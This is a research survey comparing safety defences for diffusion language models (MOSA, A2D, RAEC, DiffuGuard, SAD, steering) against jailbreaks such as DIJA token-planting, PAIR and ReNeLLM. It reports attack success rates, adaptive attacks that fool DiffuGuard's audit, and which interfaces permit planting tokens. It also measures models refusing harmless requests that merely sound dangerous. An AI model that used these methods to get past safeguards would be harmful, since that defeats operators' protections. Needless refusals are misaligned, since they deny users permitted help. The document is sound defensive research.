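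Xie and colleagues tested MOSA against eight prompt-based attacks. On AdvBench, the attacks succeeded in 65% to 80% of cases against the original LLaDA and in 4% to 14% against MOSA. They succeeded in 22% to 36% against a control that received the same training on the opening tokens, which is good evidence that the position of the trained tokens matters. Redirecting three of the attacks at the middle tokens didn't help, and their success rates stayed around 5% or lower. MOSA was weakest against attacks that hide the request in a metaphor or a longer exchange. Its general ability fell slightly, from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K and from 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval. However, these benchmarks don't test whether MOSA refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. It might, because it trains only on harmful questions, and that choice made an early version of Recovery Alignment refuse too much.

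MOSA protects much less well when an attacker plants tokens. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, a MOSA-trained LLaDA gave harmful answers 0% of the time without an attack, 24.0% with 4 planted tokens, 79.7% with 16 and 94.7% with 32. The DIJA attack succeeded against it in 86.7% of cases. These rates are close to those of reward training from blanks, as expected, since MOSA also trains only from blanks.

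The 79.7% figure is imperfect evidence about the original method because Yamabe and Sakuma retrained MOSA on PKU-SafeRLHF, a general preference dataset, treating the preferred answer as safe and the other as harmful. The original used questions from SORRY-Bench and safe sentences written to end the answer. A model trained on that data might stop earlier and do better. But the original training does not teach a model to recognise harmful tokens already in place, so the different data probably does not explain most of the failure.

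### Which states the training covers

| | Recovery Alignment | A2D | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | random fragments of an answer, up to a maximum number | random fragments of any size | a blank answer |
| Positions trained | all masked positions | all masked positions | tokens 20 to 60 |
| Trained reaction to harm | a safe answer around the fragments | end tokens | a refusal in the middle, then an end token |

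Recovery Alignment and A2D both rely on random fragments and have to generalise from them to the phrases and layouts that real attackers choose. A2D appears to do this better. On JailbreakBench requests, DIJA succeeded against it in 1.3% of cases, compared with 35.7% for Recovery Alignment. These figures come from different studies, which also reported very different results for preference optimisation under the same attack, so part of the difference may come from how each team measured success. Part of it is probably real, because DIJA's planted phrases leave gaps of fixed lengths, and an end token fits into any gap, whereas a written refusal does not always fit.

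Choosing the training states more deliberately might help both methods. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to do this for left-to-right models. For each training example, the method collects candidate states along the answer, picks the one that most strongly supports a harmful continuation, and trains the model to refuse from there. The worst state changes as the model improves, so training also gets harder over time without a fixed schedule. For a diffusion model, the search could cover only a tiny sample of the possible states.

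### Can an answer still end safely?

Yamabe and Sakuma attribute the 50.7% at step 32 to the number of planted tokens, which they say makes a contextually safe answer "practically impossible", though this depends on what counts as safe.

Planted tokens limit where a model can fit a refusal. LLaDA's stock apology needs about ten consecutive tokens. When 32 tokens are planted at random among 128 positions, the first ten positions are all free in only about 5% of answers, but about 90% of answers have ten free positions in a row somewhere. With 16 planted tokens, the first ten positions are free in only a quarter of answers, yet Recovery Alignment still keeps harmful answers to 8.3%, so the trained model must often refuse later in the answer or with different wording.

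The other judges' results also indicate that a refusal usually fits in the answer. At step 32, 85.7% of the answers after Recovery Alignment contained a phrase from the refusal list. Llama Guard 3 rated 28.3% of the answers harmful, compared with GPT-4o's 50.7%. At least 36% of the answers therefore contained a listed phrase but were still rated harmful by GPT-4o, which also judges the planted tokens, though some of the phrase matches may be false. The model has more trouble making the whole answer harmless, which may be impossible when it cannot remove any tokens. Yamabe and Sakuma also found that the failure rate rises with the share of the answer that is planted, so the same number of planted tokens causes more failures in short answers.

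However, a model can nearly always avoid adding harmful content of its own, which is all A2D aims for. In the test with one missing sentence, the model leaves the gap empty, so the attacker gets back only the text they supplied. If the program also cuts the answer at the first end token, as LLaDA's does, the output loses everything planted after the gap. With 32 scattered tokens, the first gap almost always falls within the first three positions, so the attacker would receive almost nothing.

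Wang and colleagues found earlier that committing a single refusal word after about step 8 did little for base models, which had no training in recovery. A2D changes the prediction at every remaining position. The earlier finding is compatible with late recovery under A2D if one token cannot outweigh a nearly finished answer but a trained reaction across all the blanks can.

Ending the answer leaves the user without an explanation, and after a false alarm the reply may break off for no visible reason. The defence also depends on the surrounding program, because in the formula above the ordinary words keep their relative probabilities and only the end token prevents the sampler from choosing them. That may be one reason Singh found an A2D-trained model especially vulnerable to an attacker who could alter committed tokens.

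## Safeguards that act while the text is being generated

Several teams have built safeguards that change the program running the model but not the model's weights. During generation, the program can commit different tokens, erase tokens it has already committed, or alter the network's predictions before choosing among them. These safeguards need little or no training, so an operator can add them to someone else's model. Most have modest effects, and the two strongest claims, a threefold drop in attack success and "provably safe" text, need heavy qualification.

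### Committing refusal words before they fade

In runs that end in harm, refusal words are often the network's top prediction for a while, but the sampler almost never commits them. Wang and colleagues therefore built a sampler that does, called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC). It watches the first 8 positions during the first 8 steps. At each position that is still masked, it adds up the probabilities of the words on the refusal list, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of ten words that typically open a complying answer, $m_{\text{comp}}$. It commits the most probable refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

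- $m_{\text{ref}}$ reaches the threshold used earlier to measure persistence, which is below 0.6% for both models.
- $m_{\text{ref}}$ exceeds $m_{\text{comp}}$ by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most probable tokens.

RAEC can intervene at most twice per answer. It needs no extra passes through the network because it uses only probabilities the network has already computed.

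A refusal word with a probability of 1% can therefore replace a word with a probability of 60%, as long as the more likely word is not one of the ten on the compliance list. This makes RAEC's interventions strong but also raises the risk of false alarms. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a news classification test hardly changed, but those tasks rarely sound dangerous, and Wang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that do sound dangerous.

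The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Requests | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
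| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

The slight rise on StrongREJECT comes from a single answer. The HarmBench results are stronger evidence, since the drop on LLaDA is 22 answers out of 400 and the rate on Dream roughly halves. RAEC also lowered the success rate of PAIR against LLaDA from 48% to 36%. PAIR adjusts its prompts based on the answers it gets, but it was not designed to get around RAEC.

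There is little evidence that each condition is needed. When Wang and colleagues varied the thresholds and windows one at a time, the DIJA rate on JailbreakBench ranged from 5% to 9%, compared with 8% for the undefended model. The three-step rule may also work poorly for faster models. LLaDA2.1's fast mode averages 5.9 tokens per pass, so a 32-token block takes five or six passes, and much of the answer could be in place before RAEC can act.

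### Randomness that fades out

Li and colleagues found that choosing positions at random made LLaDA somewhat safer but also worse at mathematics. Their defence, DiffuGuard, therefore uses most of its randomness at the beginning, when the first commitments matter most. At step $n$ of $T$, the sampler ranks each masked position $i$ by

$$s_n^i = (1-\alpha_n)\,c^i + \alpha_n R^i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{T-1}\right),$$

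where $c^i$ is the usual confidence score and $R^i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The starting weight $\alpha_0$ is 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream, and the weight falls to zero by the last step.

Suppose that a complying word has a confidence of 0.9 at one position, a refusal word has 0.7 at another, and the sampler commits only one of them. Without noise, it always commits the complying word. With $\alpha_n = 0.5$, the refusal word wins whenever its random number is more than 0.2 higher than the other, which has a probability of

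$$\frac{(1-0.2)^2}{2} = 0.32.$$

At LLaDA's starting weight of 0.3, the random numbers have to differ by more than 0.47, which has a probability of only 14%. The weight falls to one sixth at step 29 of a 64-step run, and from then on the noise can no longer close the gap.

The noise is symmetrical, so a complying word with 0.7 also beats a refusal word with 0.9 in 14% of cases. The method should therefore help when compliance tends to lead and do some damage when refusal does. A retest by Lee and colleagues fits this expectation. PAP, an attack that rewrites requests to sound more persuasive, seldom works on LLaDA, and DiffuGuard raised its success rate slightly on all three sets of requests, for example from 6.2% to 9.8% on JailbreakBench. The other half of DiffuGuard may have contributed to the increase.

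### Auditing the input and rewriting the answer

DiffuGuard's other half deals with text that an attacker has placed among the masks. It assumes that the input consists of a harmful request and a template around it. The program runs the network once on the bare request and averages the activations to get a vector $h_{\text{request}}$. It does the same for the full input at the first denoising step to get $h_{\text{full}}$, and measures how far apart the two vectors point:

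$$SD = 1 - \frac{h_{\text{request}}\cdot h_{\text{full}}}{\lVert h_{\text{request}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{full}}\rVert}.$$

If this distance exceeds 0.1, the model finishes the first block, and the program then masks a random 90% of the block's tokens again. The model refills those positions over eight extra steps, during which none of them may receive the token it held before.

The audit's formula uses only the input, although Li and colleagues describe it as a check on the generated block. The alarm would therefore sound even if the model had already refused. The algorithm also assumes that the split between request and template is known. Researchers who built the attack know which part is the request, but an operator who receives only the finished input would have to work it out. For a disguised request, such as fiction with a harmful question woven through it, there may be no clean split.

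The ablations show that the two halves work differently. All figures are percentages for LLaDA, and the first three columns give attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.95 | 93.65 | 98.65 | 74.68 |
| Full DiffuGuard | 21.00 | 59.62 | 51.92 | 71.65 |
| Without fading randomness | 23.95 | 63.08 | 51.92 | 74.53 |
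| Without audit and repair | 21.00 | 90.00 | 98.08 | 71.65 |

The audit and repair provide nearly all the protection against planted text but do nothing against disguised prompts. The randomness lowers the rate for disguised prompts by three points and causes almost all the loss of accuracy. An operator who worries mainly about planted text could reasonably leave out the randomness.

The repair works only if it erases almost all of the tokens. PAD's success rate was 88.1% when the program erased 75% of the tokens instead of 90%, and 30.8% when it erased 95%. Path dependence would predict this, since even a quarter of a harmful answer gives the model plenty of context to reconstruct the rest.

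### How much DiffuGuard helps

DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder, a system-prompt instruction to refuse harmful requests, lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7% across six attacks and four models. The paper's abstract attributes this reduction to DiffuGuard, which reached 27.8% on its own. Self-reminder alone averaged about 33% across the same tests, so a few sentences of text did almost as well as DiffuGuard alone. But Self-reminder is not dependable, since it raised LLaDA's average attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 41.4% to 50.7% in tests by Lee and colleagues.

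Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works, which is rare in this literature. All the attackers started from PAD. The table gives their success rates in per cent against the defended models. The rates for standard PAD match those for the combination with Self-reminder.

| Attacker | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PAD | 24.4 | 37.3 |
| Tries five sampling settings | 36.0 | 40.4 |
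| Uses the model's gradients to lower the audit's distance | 44.4 | 66.0 |
| Uses another language model to lower the audit's distance | 65.6 | 84.6 |

DiffuGuard fails in 84.6% of cases when the attacker works against the audit, while undefended models fail in 98% or more. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that DiffuGuard "maintains robust defensive capabilities".

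Other teams have compared their own methods with DiffuGuard, including Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* and Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *The Tokens Strike Back*. The next table shows DIJA's success rate against Dream in each study, in per cent.

| Study | No defence | DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 99.2 | 6.9 |
| Yusuf, Jiang and Park | 61.7 | 6.4 |
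| Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, repair may overwrite planted text | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, repair may not | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | 35.8 | 56.7 |

The studies used different requests and judges. *The Tokens Strike Back* kept both the same for its two rows but changed the repair and the distance at which the audit raises an alarm. Most of the improvement in the first of these rows probably comes from overwriting the attacker's words. That version also ruins the text, raising perplexity from 11 to 537. Llama Guard 3 still rated 84.0% of the answers unsafe, compared with 80.7% without the defence. Some of the answers counted as safe are probably gibberish that one judge rates safe and another doesn't.

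Lee and colleagues had even worse results, with 68% to 97% of Dream's answers empty, repetitive or full of stray symbols. This much breakage suggests that the defence was not working as its designers intended, so the rise from 35.8% to 56.7% is weak evidence about DiffuGuard itself. But the repair is rough even when it works as designed. In the original LLaDA tests, the whole 128-token answer formed one block, so the model had to rewrite about 115 tokens in eight steps, or roughly 14 per step, compared with two in ordinary generation.

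### Steering away from unsafe text

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), proposed by Yusuf, Jiang and Park, changes the network's predictions before the sampler ranks them. The operator supplies 500 to 1,000 examples of text to avoid. At each early step, SAD works out what those examples would suggest for every masked position and shifts the network's predictions away from that.

The idea comes from an exact equation. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current state belongs to an unsafe text. The ordinary prediction $p$ for a position is then a mixture of the predictions for unsafe and safe texts, $p = \pi\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{safe}}$. Solving for the safe part gives

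$$p_{\text{safe}} = p + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\bigl(p - p_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr).$$

If $\pi$ is 0.2 and a word has a probability of 0.3 overall and 0.9 in unsafe texts, its probability in safe texts is $0.3 + 0.25 \times (0.3 - 0.9) = 0.15$. A sampler that used $p_{\text{safe}}$ throughout would generate text as if the model had been trained only on safe texts.

This is the basis for the paper's statement that SAD steers towards "provably safe" regions. The proof assumes that the training data divide cleanly into safe and unsafe texts, that the network's predictions are perfect, and that both $\pi$ and $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ are known. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Computing $\pi$ would require comparing every state with all the safe training data, so the program uses a rough measure of similarity to the examples, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tune. It also uses the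 few hundred examples to represent all unsafe text.

Under the exact formula for comparing the text with the examples, an example drops out as soon as one visible token disagrees with it, so none would be left within a few steps. Yusuf, Jiang and Park therefore tolerate mismatches. They still compare texts position by position, so a harmful answer with the same wording as an example but starting one word later would match it poorly. They state that the working version is "not a safety certificate", and *The Tokens Strike Back*, which shares two authors with their paper, says the same about its theoretical guarantee.

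If almost every text that fits the planted words is unsafe, $\pi$ approaches 1 and the correction grows without limit, even in the exact equation, because hardly any safe text is left to steer towards.

On WildJailbreak requests, SAD lowered PAD's success rate against LLaDA from 45.6% to 29.6%, but DIJA's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. These were the best results among the settings tried. On requests without either attack, the rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%, while refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. With SAD, about nine in ten of these answers were neither refusals nor harmful, according to the automatic judges. They might be harmless replies in unusual wording or text that has little to do with the request. Yusuf, Jiang and Park caution that their judges may be sensitive to style, so someone would have to read the answers to find out.

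### Steering only where it seems necessary

*The Tokens Strike Back* introduces SADDER, a version of SAD that applies the correction only at positions where the network's activations are closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones. A variant corrects every position for the first eight steps before applying this test.

On Dream, this variant lowered PAD's success rate from 51.7% to 42.7% and DIJA's from 82.0% to 78.7%. It had a much larger effect on XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous, where refusals fell from 55.5% to 17.9%. On XSTest's unsafe requests, however, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 6.9%. Together with the missing refusals under SAD, this suggests that the correction makes the model less likely to refuse in general.

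Yusuf, Shin and colleagues also tried SADDER on models that use uniform-state diffusion, where it can correct any position at any step. On one of these models, UDLM, it lowered the rate of unsafe continuations of toxic text from 68.5% to 45.9%. On another, Duo, correcting every position was safer than correcting selected ones, but it made ordinary text worse.

A simpler alternative to SADDER is to generate eight complete answers and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. When the LLaDA base model continued toxic text, this lowered the unsafe rate from 38.6% to 19.0%, compared with 29.4% for SADDER. However, it required 256 passes through the network instead of 32, and it brought no improvement on UDLM.

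### Steering the activations and masking the prompt

Lee and colleagues intervene inside the network. They first compute a direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. At each step, the program measures how strongly the committed tokens align with this direction, giving a score $s_n$, and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$g_n = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{s_n-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right).$$

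The program does not intervene below the threshold $\tau$. Above it, the program shifts the activations at the masked positions along a second direction, which points from compliance towards refusal, and the shift reaches full strength at $\tau+\delta$. The researchers found this direction by comparing refusing and complying answers to the same request with 30% to 80% of their tokens masked. The steering therefore draws on partly written answers, including complying ones, which ordinary safety training largely leaves out.

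After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the committed tokens once. If it estimates the probability of harm above a low threshold (12% for LLaDA), the program erases the whole block and 80% of the prompt, then has the model write both again under steering. On JailbreakBench, DIJA succeeded against LLaDA in 85.5% of cases without a defence and in 63.4% with the full method. Much of this reduction depended on erasing part of the prompt, as the success rate was 82.0% without that step. The rate was 84.0% without the classifier and 73.5% without steering.

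Raising the share of erased prompt tokens from 60% to 100% lowered DIJA's success rate against Dream from 77.9% to 26.5%. At 100%, however, the model no longer has access to the question, so a harmless answer is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Erasing the prompt probably also removes the attacker's template, which would explain why it helps so much against this attack.

The method works best against a long role-play instruction placed before the request. It cut that attack's success rate on LLaDA from 32.7% to 0.7%. On Dream, where that attack rarely succeeded even without the method, the average success rate over three attacks fell only from 18.5% to 17.3%. Self-reminder reduced that average more, to 15.8%.

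Attack success also depends on when and how often the classifier checks the answer. DIJA succeeded against Dream in 59.3% of cases when the classifier checked a quarter of the way through generation, and in 76% when it checked only at the end. Checking LLaDA after every block instead of once lowered the success rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%.

### What a detector can tell the operator

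The classifier alone separates harmful from harmless states very well. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful state gets a higher score than a random harmless one, is 0.988 for LLaDA and 0.992 for Dream. Yet DIJA succeeds against LLaDA in most cases. Either the classifier misses many of these attacks, or it catches them and the rewritten answers are harmful anyway. If it caught nearly all of them, returning a fixed refusal would work far better than rewriting the answer and take less compute.

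A service that refused at every alarm would turn away many harmless users, whereas a rewrite can still leave them with an answer. Suppose the scores for harmful and harmless states follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.988 can then catch about 94.5% of harmful states while flagging about 5.5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

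Detectors also differ in what they measure. The classifier of Lee and colleagues reads the activations at committed tokens, so it works only after the model has written something. The jailbreak detector of Rahimi and colleagues tracks how close the model is to refusing at each step, which could in principle give a warning before any harmful text exists. A2D's end-token alarm can stop some requests at the first step, but it requires a model trained with A2D. These signals make an answer safe only if the program acts on them.

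### What the safeguards cost, and who has to run them

*The Tokens Strike Back* tested most of these methods on the same 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which allows a fairer comparison of false alarms than the separate papers do. Dream refuses 55.5% of these prompts even without a defence.

| Method | Extra computation | XSTest prompts refused by Dream |
|---|---|---|
| RAEC | no extra passes | no figure |
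| DiffuGuard, repair may overwrite planted text | 8% to 49% more passes | 64.1% |
| DiffuGuard, repair may not | 1% to 6% more passes | 54.6% |
| SAD | no extra passes, but a comparison with every example | 58.0% |
| SADDER, first correcting every position | the same as SAD | 17.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 19.5% more computation | 56.4% for an earlier version |

For their current version, Lee and colleagues report that Dream's refusals on XSTest fell from 33% to 24%, while those of the two LLaDA models rose slightly. Their baseline is much lower than 55.5%, presumably because the judges classify refusals differently.

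All these safeguards require the operator to control the sampler. RAEC and DiffuGuard's randomness change the sampler itself. The repair and prompt masking must be able to erase tokens, and the steering methods need access to the network's predictions or activations. Detectors only read the activations, but they need a program that responds to the alarm. A company that serves a model through its own interface can meet these conditions, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Recovery Alignment and A2D are trained into the weights, so the downloaded model includes them.

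Even a company with full control may not want to use the strongest version of DiffuGuard, because its repair step can overwrite fixed text. Diffusion models are good at filling gaps in a user's own document, and users who ask for this expect their words to stay. A false alarm would break that feature. If the repair step has to leave fixed text alone, DiffuGuard probably loses most of its protection against DIJA, judging by the two versions tested on Dream.

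## Who can alter intermediate states, and how comparable the measurements are

The network processes any sequence of tokens and masks it receives, so the surrounding software determines who can insert tokens into the intermediate states. An operator who lets users keep their own words in a text gives up some control over those states.

| Access | What it permits | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the sampler | inserting, erasing or replacing any token at any step | anyone who runs downloaded weights, and the company that hosts a model |
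| Partly filled input | fixing text around a gap before the first step | customers of infilling and editing services |
| Prompts alone | choosing the request, but no part of the answer | anyone with a chat window or a chat interface |

Users can download LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA and run them with any sampler. Inception Labs offers a commercial service that accepts partly filled input. Its *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion* describes a request that contains the code before a gap and, optionally, the code after it. Inception Labs says that its model Mercury Edit 2 returns the missing text and that code editors use this for autocompletion. *Create a code edit completion* describes a similar service that edits a region of code given its surroundings. If the sampler keeps the customer's code in the same row as the masks, that code affects the predictions just as committed tokens would. The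 service could instead pass the code to the network as an ordinary prompt, which would probably give the customer less influence.

Mercury 2 is an example of prompt-only access, since Microsoft lists it as a chat model. The same page mentions structured outputs, which let customers specify the format of an answer. A diffusion sampler could enforce a format by fixing some tokens in advance, so the table may separate prompts from partly filled input too sharply.

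Researchers have overcome refusals at both of these weaker levels of access. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2026) used partly filled inputs in their DIJA attack, described in *The Devil behind the mask*. Yamabe and Sakuma overcame refusals in LLaDA with prompts alone, and *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports the same for Google's proprietary Gemini Diffusion.

These papers differ on what access DIJA needs. Wen and colleagues describe its inputs as prompts, Yamabe and Sakuma list it among attacks that intervene in denoising, and *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* classes it as white-box, meaning the attacker has access to the model's internals. The disagreement is mostly about the interface. In research code, the experimenter passes the whole row of tokens and masks to the model, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow. An infilling service might let users do this in a limited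 way.

### The open-weights objection

Someone who controls the sampler of a downloaded model also has its weights, and can use them to remove refusals more thoroughly. Qi and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples was enough to do this to Llama 2. LLaDA doesn't even require fine-tuning, because its base model, which seldom refuses, is also available. A weakness in the sampler therefore adds little to what such a person can already do.

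This objection is correct for people who run their own copy of the model. It doesn't apply to customers of a hosted infilling or editing service, who can't retrain the model but can supply text that it has to work around. None of the studies discussed here tested Mercury Edit 2 on harmful requests, so we don't know how much this matters in practice. Mercury Edit 2 also takes much more restricted inputs than DIJA uses, since each request has only one gap and the model is built for code. The provider can run a guard model on each request, but the guard model would have to check the supplied text and the filled gap together, because the filled gap might look harmless by itself.

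Attacks that use only prompts can also target hosted models, but they only partly answer the objection. Yamabe and Sakuma's attack submits only a prompt, but computing that prompt requires the model's weights. An attacker with the weights could retrain the model instead, so the attack answers the objection only if the prompt also works on a hosted model whose weights the attacker lacks. Their experiments don't test this. The attack on Gemini Diffusion needed no weights, but it adapts a technique from attacks on autoregressive models, so its success doesn't show that contaminated intermediate states were the cause.

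The best reply is that planting tokens is useful for diagnosis, regardless of who can do it. Recovery Alignment, which trains on planted tokens, made LLaDA much more resistant to PAIR, an attack that uses only prompts. The same training starting from blank answers helped much less. If contaminated states arose only when someone tampered with the sampler, training on them should not have helped against PAIR. This reply also has limits, because the extra training on these states made no clear difference against ReNeLLM, another prompt-only attack, when GPT-4o was the judge.

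### Four studies of the same model

The case for taking the weakness seriously rests on attack success rates, which differ greatly between papers. The table gives these rates for LLaDA Instruct, in per cent. All are for JailbreakBench, except possibly Wang and colleagues' rates for ReNeLLM and PAIR, for which they don't name the requests they used.

| Study and judge | No attack | DIJA | ReNeLLM | PAIR |
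|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil behind the mask*, Llama 3 70B | 0 | 81 | 80 | 29 |
| *The Devil behind the mask*, keywords | 0 | 95 | 96 | 38 |
| Yamabe and Sakuma, GPT-4o | 2.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 44.3 |
| Yamabe and Sakuma, Llama Guard 3 | 1.0 | 83.0 | 77.3 | 5.0 |
| Yamabe and Sakuma, keywords | 5.3 | 86.7 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
| *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, GPT-4o | 15 | 81 | 63 | 18 |
| *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, keywords | 29 | 95 | 97 | 66 |
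| Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 48.0 |

The table contains fewer independent measurements of DIJA than it appears to. The figures for LLaDA and Dream in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* are within a point of those in *The Devil behind the mask* on two test sets, so the later paper's figures were probably copied from the earlier one. But on JailbreakBench, Jeung and colleagues measured 87.5% and Lee and colleagues measured 85.5%, so the 8% from Wang and colleagues is clearly the outlier.

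### Why DIJA succeeds in 92% of cases or in 8%

Llama Guard 3 gives 83.0% in one study and 8.0% in the other, so the choice of judge can't explain this gap. Wang and colleagues also had the moderation model Beaver-Dam and two people grade their answers, and got 12% to 14%.

The answers themselves also differed, with LLaDA apparently apologising far more often in one study than in the other two. Wang and colleagues report that 95% of LLaDA's safe answers under DIJA followed the usual apology, or at least 87 of all 100 answers. In *The Devil behind the mask*, only 5% of the answers contained a phrase from the refusal list. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, 13.3% did, even though their list includes everyday words.

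The model version doesn't explain this either. Both teams used the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA Instruct, and the newer LLaDA 1.5 gives almost the same rates where DIJA works (89.7% for Yamabe and Sakuma). Answer length is an unlikely cause, since Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 tokens, as did Wang and colleagues when they planted phrases. DIJA relies on another language model to write its inputs, but *The Devil behind the mask* reports 81% with either of the two models tested.

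The remaining possible explanation is the implementation. Wang and colleagues' published procedure for their own sampler starts generation with the prompt followed by a completely masked answer. If they ran DIJA this way, its text was in the prompt and LLaDA generated the whole answer from masks, so the attack lost the access it needs to work. This would explain the apologies, but the paper doesn't describe how the team applied DIJA, so no explanation is established. All three teams have released their code, and running identical inputs through each program would probably settle the question.

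Wang and colleagues tested RAEC as a defence against DIJA and found a small improvement. If their runs started from blank answers, that improvement is almost no evidence that RAEC protects against planted text.

### Why ReNeLLM succeeds in 92.7% of cases or in 63%

Different scoring thresholds probably explain at least part of the difference here. In both papers, GPT-4o scores answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Yamabe and Sakuma count an answer as harmful from 3 upwards, while *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* counts only a 5 as a success on this scale. A score of 3 means the model engages with the request without precautions, but the answer isn't glaringly inappropriate.

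The average scores allow a rough conversion. Let $s$ be the share of answers that score 1 or 2, and $\bar{h}$ the average score. Those answers score at most 2 and the others at most 5, so

$$\bar{h} \le 2s + 5(1-s), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s \le \frac{5-\bar{h}}{3}.$$

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports an average score of 4.25 for ReNeLLM on LLaDA, so at most 25% of the answers can have scored below 3. Yamabe and Sakuma count a score of 3 or more as a success, so by their rule the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time. The average in *The Devil behind the mask* is 4.8, which implies a success rate of at least about 92%, although the rate was 80% under the paper's other judge.

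If GPT-4o applied the scale the same way in both studies, the cut-off thus accounts for at least 12 of the 30 points between 63% and 92.7%, and possibly all of them. It may not have, because the grading instructions differ slightly. One gives the judge the harmful goal and the other gives it the prompt, which matters for an attack that rewrites the request. ReNeLLM also uses another language model, so two teams will not send LLaDA the same prompts, and no experiment separates the effects of the cut-off, the grading instructions and the prompts.

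Keyword rates are also hard to compare because the papers use different lists of refusal phrases. Yamabe and Sakuma's list contains the 28 phrases that *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* uses and 13 more, including "However" and "crime". A longer list makes more answers count as refusals, which helps explain why the keyword rate for ReNeLLM is 65.0% in one paper and 97% in the other.

Wang and colleagues' rate for ReNeLLM, 0.33%, is again far from everyone else's. They got the same rate for the original requests, so the attack had no effect in their setup. For PAIR, however, they report 48%, while Yamabe and Sakuma, who also use Llama Guard 3, report 5.0%. Yamabe and Sakuma looked at the answers to PAIR's prompts and found that the attack sometimes rewrites a request until it is no longer harmful, so a harmless answer without an apology is correct. That could explain a low rate from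 a guard model, but not why Wang and colleagues' rate is nearly ten times as high.

### Differences before any attack

The column without an attack is a useful check on comparability because attack implementations cannot affect it. Excluding keyword counts, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 15% of plain requests in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* and to 0–2% in the other studies. The judge is probably not the main reason for the difference, since 29% of the answers also lacked any refusal phrase.

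One possible explanation is generation speed. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* generated 128 tokens in 32 steps, or four per step, whereas Yamabe and Sakuma used one per step. If faster generation weakens refusals, safety tests at one token per step would overestimate the safety of commercial services, which use diffusion for its speed. The comparison is only suggestive because the two setups may differ in other ways. A simple experiment could test the explanation by varying only the number of steps.

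Answer length can also change the baseline. Yamabe and Sakuma tried lengths from 32 to 512 tokens and found that the original model became more harmful at 512 even with no planted tokens. They suggest that a long row of masks prompts the network for a long answer, and refusals are short. *The Devil behind the mask* gives an example of the same effect, in which LLaDA 1.5 refuses a request when the answer is short but produces potentially harmful content when it is longer. Any success rate should therefore be reported with both the number of steps and the answer length.

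### What 7 and 8 billion parameters can show

Nearly all the evidence from planted tokens comes from LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA, with 8 billion parameters each, and Dream, with 7 billion. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on these basic designs as a limitation of their study. A small test on DiffusionGemma is one exception.

The attack drew unsafe answers from Gemini Diffusion on five of ten requests, which the researchers entered by hand because they had no public interface for automated tests. The result shows that the attack can work on a proprietary model, but it gives little information about how often, since the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers runs from about 19% to 81%.

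It is unclear whether larger models are more or less vulnerable. A more capable model should recognise more disguised requests, but it should also be better at fitting its text to the words already in place, which is how a planted phrase leads to a harmful answer. A team could test which effect is stronger by planting the same tokens in the 16-billion and 100-billion-parameter versions of LLaDA2.1, with editing switched off.
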